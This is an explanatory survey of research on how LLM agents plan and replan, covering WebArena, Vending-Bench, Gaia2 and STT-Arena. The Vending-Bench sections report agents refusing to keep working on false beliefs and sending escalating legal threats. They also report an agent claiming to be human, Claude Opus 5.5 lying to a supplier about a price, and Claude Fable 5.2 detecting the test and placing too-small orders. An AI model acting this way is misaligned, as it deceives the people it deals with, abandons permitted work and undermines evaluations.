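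When the plan was only in the context, agents often departed from it. On WebArena, they carried out all the steps in order in 68% of runs with DeepSeek, 61% with Gemma and 42% with Qwen. On the other three benchmarks, this share ranged from 12% to 45%. Agents followed long plans least often. On WebArena, Qwen followed 59% of plans with four or five steps, but 5% of those with more than ten.

These figures are rough. A program classified each run as following its plan or not, and its agreement with human reviewers was just over 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two reviewers agreed with each other about as poorly, at 0.35. It is often unclear whether a series of actions counts as following a plan. Departing from a plan can also be the right decision if the agent has discovered that the plan won't work.

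The table shows the share of WebArena tasks solved, averaged over three runs. In the last row, the agent reviewed the rest of the plan after each step and changed it when necessary.

| Use of the plan | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 45.5% | 33.2% | 31.8% |
| Plan in context, not enforced | 47.2% | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 37.2% | 36.4% | 29.0% |
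| Plan reviewed after each step, enforced | 38.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% |

Adding a plan to the context changed the success rate by less than two percentage points, which supports the concern that a plan may have little influence on an agent free to ignore it. But enforcing a plan did not reliably improve success either, and DeepSeek did worse under both kinds of enforced plan than with no plan.

Once the scaffold enforced the plan, whether revising it helped depended on the task. In the household simulation, reviewing the plan after each step beat a fixed plan for all three models, by 3.5 to 11.2 points. This may be because the agent discovers where things are only as it searches the rooms. In the software repairs, Qwen and Gemma did better with a fixed plan. Across the twelve combinations of four benchmarks and three models, reviewing the plan did better in seven and worse in five.

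Household tasks also show why adherence, the share of planned steps an agent completes, is a poor measure of success. Agents completed 86% to 93% of the steps in their fixed plans and 100% of the steps in plans they kept reviewing. The 100% figure means little because an agent that keeps revising its plan can remove steps it would have failed to complete. Ratings of plan quality were only weakly related to success.

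The best method on WebArena for both DeepSeek and Qwen wrote several plans, carried out each one separately and chose the best result, without revising any of the plans. It solved about 58% of tasks with either model. It also beat a similar number of runs without plans, so the extra attempts do not fully explain its advantage. The method suits a test site better than a real one, where an agent that tried three plans for booking a flight could buy three tickets.

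Repeating a plan can help even when the plan doesn't change. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs by coding agents given a plan to find a bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. Repeating the plan every five steps made the agents follow it more closely and solve more problems. Some of the benefit of replanning at every step may therefore come from showing the model the plan again. As in Plan-and-Act, agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

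### Training agents to decide when to plan

A fixed schedule makes the agent plan too often in some tasks and too rarely in others. Paglieri and colleagues found that agents did best when they replanned at intermediate intervals, and they trained a small model to decide for itself when to plan. When the model learned only by trial and error, the version that could write plans did worse than one that never planned. Planning helped only when the model first learned from examples of an agent writing plans and acting on them.

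Even after the trial-and-error stage, the agent completed only 20% of its plans by another model's assessment, up from 16% before. It dropped or changed a plan in response to new circumstances 41% of the time, up from 35%. A higher penalty for planning made it write fewer plans with little loss in performance, so it may have learned to do some of the planning without writing it down. Written plans were still useful because people could supply their own. With human plans, Paglieri and colleagues' agent collected diamonds in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game, which it never did alone.

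*When to Plan* (2026) trains a separate controller to switch between a fast agent that only reacts and a slower one that plans, in simulated control tasks such as pushing a box. The controller needed the task's history as well as its current state. Without the history, its performance in the box-pushing task was 4.5 times worse, apparently because it could no longer detect whether the fast agent was making progress.

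A simple rule can sometimes determine when to replan, without training. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent works alongside a partner and replans when the partner's actions contradict the agent's expectations. It usually replanned only a few times per run. Agents that replanned every ten steps, or whenever another model advised it, often did so dozens of times, and none of them scored consistently higher.

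Constant replanning always takes more computation, but its effect on accuracy varies. It reduced accuracy in Paglieri and colleagues' experiments. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), however, a controller that pushes a block completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. The controller relies on a learned model of how the block will move, so its predictions can drift from the block's real position unless it keeps correcting them. Replanning at every step required 3.8 times as many replans per step as replanning every four steps.

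### Poor first plans and real changes

Most of the evidence from websites concerns first plans that were incomplete or hard to carry out. WebArena and WebArena-Lite use copies of websites in a closed test environment, where only the agent's actions change the content. Mind2Web uses recorded pages, and the data in Otani and colleagues' lookups stayed the same. Aghzal and colleagues used live sites that could have changed during a task, but they did not introduce or measure such changes, and the executor caused most of the failures they describe.

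The environment changed in Crafter, where enemies attack and night falls, and in the tests with a partner, but neither involved websites. *DynaRev* (2026) changes the user's goal partway through web tasks and finds that agents can respond correctly at first but still violate the new requirement by the end.

The gains from replanning at every step in Plan-and-Act may therefore not carry over to a changing website. The planner receives the current page, the earlier plans and the actions so far. While the agent is filling in the hotel form, the planner cannot detect that the flight on another site now costs €210, even if it rewrites the plan after every click.

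## Vending-Bench: long runs and beliefs that go unchecked

Most of the web tasks above take an agent a few dozen actions at most. An agent that runs a business has to work for months, and its decisions depend on its beliefs about earlier ones, such as which orders it placed and whether the goods have arrived. If one of these beliefs is false and the agent never checks it, later decisions can fail even though nothing outside the agent has changed.

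*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested AI agents on long runs of a simulated vending machine business. Each part of the job is simple, so a failure is more likely to come from losing track of the business than from a lack of skill.

### How the simulated business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders goods from them by email. The goods reach a storage room a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are available. A second agent, which stands in for a human worker, moves goods from storage to the vending machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each tool use advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

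A program calculates each day's sales. Every product has a usual level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly customers react to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 20% above the reference would cut sales by about 30%. Sales also depend on the weekday, month, weather and variety of goods, with some random noise. The agent does not see these settings and has to learn about them from its sales.

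The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, or roughly 22,000 words. It can keep older information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries or a searchable database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes its cash, any money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

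### The first results

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in early 2025. One person also did the job for five hours with the same tools, covering 67 simulated days.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | Did not stop |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
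| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs but sold nothing in its worst. In its best run, it tracked each product's stock and average daily sales, and noticed that it sold more at weekends. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run and failed within a few days in the other four. The average of five such runs is therefore a poor predictor of the next run.

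### A delivery the agent never confirmed

Each order confirmation gave the agent an expected delivery date. Many of the failures began on the morning of that date, when the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and the second agent reported errors because the goods were not in storage.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent looked for another explanation instead of waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage room again. The table shows its beliefs throughout the run.

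| What the agent believed | What was true | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| The goods had arrived | They were still on their way | Tried to stock the machine |
| The vending system had failed | The system was working | Looked for a support team, which did not exist |
| Ten days without sales would end the business | Only ten days of unpaid fees would | Announced that the business was closing |
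| The business had closed and owed no more fees | It was still open, at $2 a day | Tried to report the fees to the FBI as theft |
| There was no business left to run | It could still have stocked the machine and sold goods | Refused to continue |

Most of these actions would make some sense if the beliefs behind them were true. For instance, it would be wrong for a company to keep charging a closed business. The agent did replan several times, but each new plan started from the same false account of what had happened.

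o3-mini's worst run started with the same mistake about a delivery. Later the model began writing its tool calls as plain text, which the scaffold could not run, and it did nothing useful for the last 1,300 or so messages.

Agents rarely recovered from such failures, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did once. It declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing almost nothing. Then it reread a delivery email and noticed that the date was after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and began making sales.

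### Whether a full context caused the failures

Full contexts do not seem to explain why the agents failed. Backlund and Petersson found that the day each model's sales stopped did not coincide with the day its context filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled up.

Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But this figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its context was full. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests they come from a single run.

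Even the higher figure would not show that a full context causes failure, because a model that uses many messages per simulated day both fills its context on an earlier date and gets through fewer days before the run ends. A more direct test varied the context limit for GPT-4o mini. The agent did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, and better with 10,000, so losing access to older messages is unlikely to be the main reason this model failed.

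### Errors in a world that never changes

A business simulation is too complex to show exactly why an agent's performance declines. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a fixed list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the list supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

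All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in the main test, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The models in this test answered without first writing out any reasoning.

If a model has the same probability p of completing each step correctly and cannot fix its mistakes, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, as in the regularly checked plan in the first section, this is 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is 693. Because improving accuracy by less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task about ten times longer, Sinha and colleagues warn that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

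The formula assumes constant accuracy, but the models became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, so a model that had reached 40 instead of the correct 45 still got credit for adding 10 and answering 50. Early mistakes carrying over into later totals therefore don't fully explain the decline.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the models in the main test were still less accurate than at the start, so a longer context did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, because the model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and after a long series of wrong answers,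 another wrong answer may be a plausible continuation.

Larger models handled long tasks better, but they were no better at handling errors in their history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse when it contained mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in failed runs from more realistic tests, using another team's notes on what went wrong. They estimate that something similar occurred in 48% of the failures in the household simulation ALFWorld, 33% in the simulated shop WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. These estimates depend on judgement because it is often unclear in such tasks whether a step was a mistake.

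### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In the running-total task, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the mistakes did not affect their accuracy.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

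Telling a model to check its previous total was less effective. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Removing old turns from the context worked better. This method suits keeping a running total, because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. But a shopkeeping agent that lost its older messages might forget an order it had already paid for.

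An agent has to check the storage room to find out whether a delivery has arrived. It can't work this out by thinking harder, as it can with the running total, for which all the information needed is in the context. This may be why o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the same mistake about a delivery as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Real shops and a harder simulation

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money, and employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. According to Anthropic, the agent also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and no change in the shop could explain this false belief.

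Andon Labs' other real vending machines did no better that year. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. It attributes this to weak long-term planning and poor judgement, including a habit of pleasing customers at the expense of profit.

Andon Labs drew on these experiences for *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the simulation. Each run now covers a year, unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the score is the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or substitute a worse deal for the one they offered. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

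The table shows average balances as of September 2026, mostly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These balances are not comparable with the 2025 scores because the rules have changed.

| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
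| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

The best models no longer typically collapse in the way that ended so many early runs. Andon Labs reports that these models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of decline. Their results still vary between runs, with a margin of $1,074 either side of the average for GPT-6 Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

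Models still form false beliefs, and Andon Labs notes that they misremember prices all the time. Claude Fable 5.2 had a more unusual problem when it was tested in November 2026. It knew that it was in a test and remembered details from the Vending-Bench paper, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a set-up, and it also doubted that the companies it dealt with were real. Although it needed stock to earn money even in a test, it placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and it finished 12th.

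The final balance also depends on skills other than keeping track of the business, such as negotiating. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

In the newest successor, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had made at most four sales each and lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money, so these figures don't yet show how well the agents can run one.

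### Separating an agent's errors from outside changes

In the running-total task, accuracy fell although nothing outside the model changed. A lower success rate on longer tasks therefore does not by itself show that changes in the environment made the agent's plans inaccurate. The cause is harder to identify in Vending-Bench 2, where an agent may earn little because its supplier closed or because it forgot what it had ordered. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation with vending machines at several sites, makes the general point that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

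One way to measure how many failures are due to unexpected changes is to run the same tasks in a copy of the environment without those changes. Suppose an agent completes 50% of its 40-step tasks in the changing version and 70% in the unchanging one. It fails 30% of the tasks even without the changes, so they account for only 20 percentage points of its 50% failure rate.

A simulation's records can show whether the belief behind a single failure was ever true. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet first tried to stock the machine, it believed the goods had arrived, but they had not, so its belief was false from the start. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storage room once, correctly found that its order had not arrived, and never looked again. Its belief became false when the goods came, but it kept accusing the supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. It emailed every day, shortening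 its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Another look at the storage room after the delivery would have corrected both agents' mistakes.

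## Gaia2: when the world changes while the agent is thinking

In Vending-Bench, the clock advances only when the agent uses a tool, so thinking takes no simulated time. Outside a simulation, fares rise and messages arrive while a model is still generating text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of that delay by giving agents from several companies a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model writes.

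### The simulated phone

Researchers at Meta built the phone, which has 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar, a shop and a cab service. The agent has 101 tools for using them. Human annotators wrote 800 tasks, 160 in each of five categories. Execution tasks require a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. In Adaptability tasks, the agent's own actions cause something to change. For example, a friend replies to the agent's email and suggests another time. Time tasks require the agent to act at a particular moment. In one, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The other two categories test whether the agent can search for information and whether it notices unclear requests.

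If the model takes 40 seconds to choose its next action, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and anything scheduled for that period happens. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that waits for a set time or for the next notification. The simulation then skips ahead, so a task that spans hours can run in minutes.

The agent is notified of only some changes. At the default setting, it receives a notification when an email or message arrives, when someone adds or deletes a calendar event, or when an order or cab ride is cancelled. It receives none for new products, discount codes or flats for rent. The fare rise in the Lisbon example is like these, because the agent finds out only if it looks. In one Time task, the agent must buy red running shoes once the shop has them in size 6 for under $100, so it has to keep checking.

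The agent works in a ReAct loop with one tool call per step. Before each step, the scaffold adds any waiting notifications to the model's context. A message that arrives while the model is generating text therefore has no effect until the next step, however urgent it is.

### How Gaia2 grades a run

For each task, the annotators recorded the smallest set of write actions that completes it, and their order where order matters. The agent can take any number of read actions, but it must use each write tool exactly as often as the annotators' solution does. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, as well as the order of the actions and, where the task sets a time, their timing. A language model judges free text. On 450 runs labelled by people, this method scored 0.98 for agreement with the labels, compared with 0.72 for a language model that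 judged each run as a whole.

An agent fails if it puts a calendar event in the wrong place, even if it then corrects the mistake. Froger and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a safety test may need to distinguish a run without mistakes from one in which the agent corrected them. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated the tasks into ten languages for *OmnilingualGAIA2* and found that the rule also penalises harmless corrections. The rule is strict on agents with outdated plans, because acting on old information counts as a failure however quickly the agent repairs the damage.

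### Two calls that change

In a conference talk in April 2026, Froger and colleagues presented an Adaptability task in which the user asks the agent to schedule a phone call with Kaitlyn at 9 AM tomorrow and one with Adelaide at 8 AM on Friday, and to email the details. The user adds that if either person reschedules, the agent should update the calendar, and if that causes a conflict, it should cancel and notify the attendees. If either person cancels, the agent should email to ask about a new time.

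The agent creates both events, sends the emails and reports back to the user. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to 9 AM on Friday. Both calendar events are now out of date, so the agent has to delete Adelaide's, ask her for another time, and move Kaitlyn's from tomorrow to Friday.

According to the talk, the agent must also detect a conflict between the two Friday times. Since Adelaide has cancelled, the two times can conflict only if her old event is still in the calendar and runs past 9 AM. An agent that assumed her event was still happening might cancel Kaitlyn's call to make room for it.

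This task does not depend on how fast the agent thinks. In all Adaptability tasks, the changes come only after the agent has finished the original request and reported to the user, so the environment stays the same while it makes its first plan. The agent also gets notifications of the replies, and the user has already said how to handle them. A fare rise during a booking would be harder, because the agent would get no notification and the user may not have said what to do.

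### The first scores

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, in per cent. The words in brackets show how much GPT-5 reasoned before it acted.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
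| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 with Execution and Adaptability but hurt it on Time. At the high reasoning setting, it failed all 160 Time tasks in all three attempts. GPT-4o, an older model that succeeded in only one in twelve Execution attempts, did at least as well on Time as any version of GPT-5.

Unexpected changes may explain only part of the 29-point gap between GPT-5 (high)'s Execution score (69.2%) and its Adaptability score (40.4%). The two categories contain different tasks, and the Adaptability tasks might be harder even if nothing changed. An agent can also fail an Adaptability task before the change happens, because the simulation normally triggers the change only if the agent has completed the first part correctly. For example, an agent that gets Kaitlyn's email address wrong never learns that she wants to move the call. If GPT-5 (high) completed the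 first parts as often as it completed Execution tasks, it dealt correctly with 58% of the changes it reached (40.4 ÷ 69.2).

### Removing thinking time from the clock

Froger and colleagues repeated the Time tasks in an "instant" mode, in which generating text takes no simulated time. The model and the tasks stay the same, so the difference in score comes from the delay.

| Model | Clock runs while the model writes | Writing takes no time |
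|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |

Claude did better than GPT-5 when time passed while the models were thinking, but GPT-5 did better when that delay was removed. GPT-5 could work out what to do in about a third of the attempts, but never in time.

The time limits explain why. An action can come up to 5 seconds before the reference time or up to 25 seconds after it. When a task calls for an immediate response, the reference time is 2 seconds after the event, so the agent has 27 seconds to act. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds and a message arrives just after a step has begun. The agent finishes that step before it sees the message, then takes another step to respond, almost 40 seconds after the message arrived. An agent that was already waiting for a notification would respond after 20 seconds and pass, but if it had to look something up first,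 it would need two steps and miss the limit too.

A slow agent can act too late even when its plan is still correct. For example, if nobody replies about the cab, the agent should still order one after three minutes, but it may not do so in time. In other tasks, a late action may also be based on outdated information. The scores do not distinguish between these two cases.

Even with no delay, GPT-5 failed almost two thirds of its attempts. Some tasks require several actions within a narrow window, which is difficult for an agent that makes one tool call at a time, so Froger and colleagues also tried a scaffold that allows several calls at once. With this scaffold, GPT-5 (low) took an average of 207 seconds less on Time tasks, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. Froger and colleagues conclude that the main limits are in the models, including how well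 the models plan around time.

### Models released in 2026

Caciolai and colleagues tested seven newer models on four of the five categories in August 2026. The table shows their results on the English versions. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 63.1% |
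| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 73.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 68.8% | 48.1% |

These scores are much higher than those of 2025, but they count the best of three attempts, which raises them considerably. A model that succeeds in 40.4% of its attempts, as GPT-5 (high) did on Adaptability, could solve up to 1 − 0.596³, or 79%, of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks each time. The 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore probably reflects some real progress, but we can't tell how much from the two scores, which also came from different scaffolds.

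All seven models still scored 4 to 22 points lower on Adaptability than on Execution. The ranking of the middle models is unreliable, since a difference of a few points on 160 tasks could be due to chance.

Caciolai and colleagues left out the Time tasks. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no entries after September 2025, and its best Time score is 8.5%, for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking. Newer models may be faster or may think for longer, so their scores on other tasks do not show how they would do on the Time tasks.

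### Plans that expire before they are finished

An agent that notices its plan is out of date can make a new one, but that one may also be out of date by the time it is ready. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* measured how often this happens in route planning. A conventional planning program, with no language model, searched for a path across a grid where obstacles appeared and disappeared. The researchers compared how long each plan took to find with how long it stayed valid.

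Planning took longer in 0.6% of cases on a map of irregular rooms and long hallways, in 10.8% on a random map, and in 11.1% on a map of regular rooms. This setting favoured replanning because a plan took only milliseconds to compute. A language model may need seconds or minutes to produce a plan.

Suppose the planner needs 6 milliseconds and each plan stays valid for only 4 milliseconds from when planning starts. Every plan then expires 2 milliseconds before it is ready. If the agent discards each expired plan and plans again from the current situation, it never takes its first step, even though a good route exists at every moment. If it follows an expired plan instead, it may not discover that the plan is invalid until it has almost completed it, and may then be somewhere unsafe.

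The percentages measure how often a single plan expired too early. An agent whose plan expired can still succeed on a second attempt if it finds the next plan faster or that plan stays valid longer.

### Planning for every start time

The paper's remedy is to plan in advance for every time the agent might set off. In its example, a robot waits for a restaurant to finish cooking a meal. The robot can reach the customer in 10 minutes by a fast road or in 20 by a slow one, but a freight train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. While the meal is cooking, the robot works out the best plan for each possible departure time.

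| Departure | Best plan | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:20 | Fast road | 10 minutes after departure |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | Slow road | 20 minutes after departure |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | Wait for the train to pass, then fast road | 3:50 |
| After 3:40 | Fast road | 10 minutes after departure |

When the meal is ready, the robot looks up the current time in the table and leaves at once. In the experiments, a lookup took less than a microsecond, which was too short for the plan to expire.

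Preparing for every possible situation usually takes too much computation, as it did in Tileworld. An any-start-time plan avoids this because only the departure time is unknown. The paper proves that the plan's size grows at most in proportion to the problem's size, measured by the number of separate periods when each place and each move is available.

Computing such a plan can still be slow. The researchers asked for plans covering the next 100 seconds of departures. On the map of irregular rooms, their algorithm finished within 30 minutes in 60% of cases and within 100 seconds in 34%. The figures were 78% and 36% on the random map, and 96% and 80% on the map of regular rooms. When the algorithm finished within 100 seconds, an agent could keep extending its table before the departures already in it had passed.

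The method has to know every future change in advance. A railway timetable provides this information, but an agent can't look up when Kaitlyn will move her call or what a flight will cost on Wednesday. A language-model agent could still use part of the idea by preparing for changes it can foresee. In the cab task, it has three minutes to look up the address and decide on the details of the order, so that if nobody replies, it needs only one quick tool call.

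### Faster models and shorter thinking

A faster model would reduce the delay. Testing the same model in instant mode, which removes the delay entirely, gives an upper limit on how much this can help. For GPT-5 (high), that limit is a gain of about 34 points on the Time tasks.

Having a model think less can also hurt its performance. When GPT-5 went from its high to its minimal reasoning setting, its score rose 5 points on Time but fell 37 on Execution. Froger and colleagues therefore recommend that agents think briefly about routine or urgent steps and at length only when a step is hard and there is time. They did not test an agent that does this. It would have to judge early in its thinking how long it could continue without acting too late.

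Cutting off a model's reasoning when time runs out works badly. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* with DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, in games that continued while it reasoned. R1 scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.39. R1 usually had no useful move ready when time ran out.

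### A quick process beside a slow one

Wen and colleagues got much better results by running both models at once. They used three games in which the agent had to do different tasks: cross a road full of moving cars in Freeway, steer a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear in Snake, and prepare soup with a partner who acts independently in Overcooked. Each game advanced after a fixed number of generated tokens, whether or not the agent had chosen a move.

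Their system, AgileThinker, has a slow planner that keeps reasoning about a long sequence of moves while the game continues. Towards the end of each turn, a quick model reads the latest state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. The planner's information is old by then, but much of its reasoning is still useful. In one game of Snake, the planner correctly worked out that eating the nearest apple would trap the snake. When the planner worked alone, the snake kept moving while it reasoned, and the finished plan steered the snake into a wall. When the quick model worked alone, it went for the nearest apple and got trapped. Together, they avoided the trap and headed for a safer apple.

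The table shows average scores across the games. In the first comparison, the time per turn drops from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 at medium difficulty. In the second, the games get harder while the time stays at 8,000 tokens per turn.

| Agent | Long turns → short turns | Easy → hard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow planner alone | 0.92 → 0.05 | |
| Quick model alone | | 0.89 → 0.15 |
| Both together | 0.90 → 0.58 | 0.88 → 0.50 |

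The combination had an advantage when the agent had to think ahead while the environment kept changing. When turns were long or the games were easy, one model was enough.

Wen and colleagues had used token limits in place of real time, so they repeated the test with an ordinary clock. The combination again scored highest in all three games. It scored 0.88 in Freeway, compared with 0.24 for the quick model alone, 0.45 compared with 0.37 in Snake, and 0.89 compared with 0.57 in Overcooked. Each turn lasted six minutes, though, far longer than the 27 seconds Gaia2 allows for an immediate response. DeepSeek R1 was slow, and an agent would need a faster planner to keep pace with a phone.

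The quick model also needs enough time to use the planner's advice, and it scored poorly with only 500 tokens per turn. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, so a designer has to tune it for each setting. Another obstacle is that the quick model reads the planner's unfinished reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not make available at the time.

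### When a main agent waits for its helpers

Dividing a task between agents can add another delay. In many systems, a main agent hands a subtask to a sub-agent and waits for the result. If the subtask becomes outdated in the meantime, the main agent cannot revise it until the sub-agent finishes or runs out of time.

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how rarely such a correction comes in time. Suppose a sub-agent works for 20 steps, the change is equally likely to happen at any of them, and the main agent must respond within 5 steps to save the task. The main agent can do so only if the change happens during the last 5 steps, which has a 25% probability (5 ÷ 20). If the sub-agent works for 50 steps, the probability is 10%.

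In Feng and colleagues' system, a sub-agent can pause at any point, explain the problem and ask for a new subgoal, more tools or more steps. It then continues with its earlier work in its context. Across three benchmarks, one of which used Gaia2 tasks, this raised success by an average of 9.1% relative to the best alternative, which would turn a success rate of 50% into about 55%. The sub-agent still has to recognise a problem before it can ask for help, so it has no reason to pause for a change it has not seen.

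## STT-Arena: when an event makes the plan unworkable

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 227 tasks in which an event makes the agent's plan unworkable while the agent is still carrying it out, as a road closure could halfway through a delivery. This is harder than Gaia2's Adaptability tasks, where the changes come after the agent has finished the original request and the user has already said how to respond.

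STT-Arena is short for Spatio-Temporal Tool-Use Arena, and is called "spatio-temporal" because each event depends on time, place or both. In one of the paper's examples, which is much like the Lisbon case, fares change while the agent is buying the cheapest flight.

### How the events work

Each task takes place in a small simulated system, such as a booking service or a delivery network, which the agent reads and changes with tools. A hidden trigger changes the system's state or the available tools once a certain condition is met. Some triggers fire once, while others keep interfering until the agent takes a suitable recovery step.

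In an example from the design process, the agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. It creates the shipment, checks the clinic's opening hours and sends the insulin in a refrigerated vehicle. An emergency order then makes the clinic close at noon instead of 17:00, and the delivery deadline moves to 10:00. The agent has to cancel the delivery and send another vehicle by a direct route.

Hui and colleagues checked that each event made the original plan fail, since a change that leaves the plan intact would not test replanning. One model wrote a plan that assumed no event would happen, and another ran it with the trigger in place. The researchers kept a task only if the trigger fired on schedule, made the intended change and stopped the plan from reaching its goal.

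The simulated clock does not depend on how long the model thinks, so the delays that hurt GPT-5 in Gaia2 have no effect here. The designers also put the triggers in state-reading tools that a normal run would use, so an agent that follows its plan should see some evidence of the change. STT-Arena therefore mainly tests how agents respond to a change, and less whether they remember to look for one.

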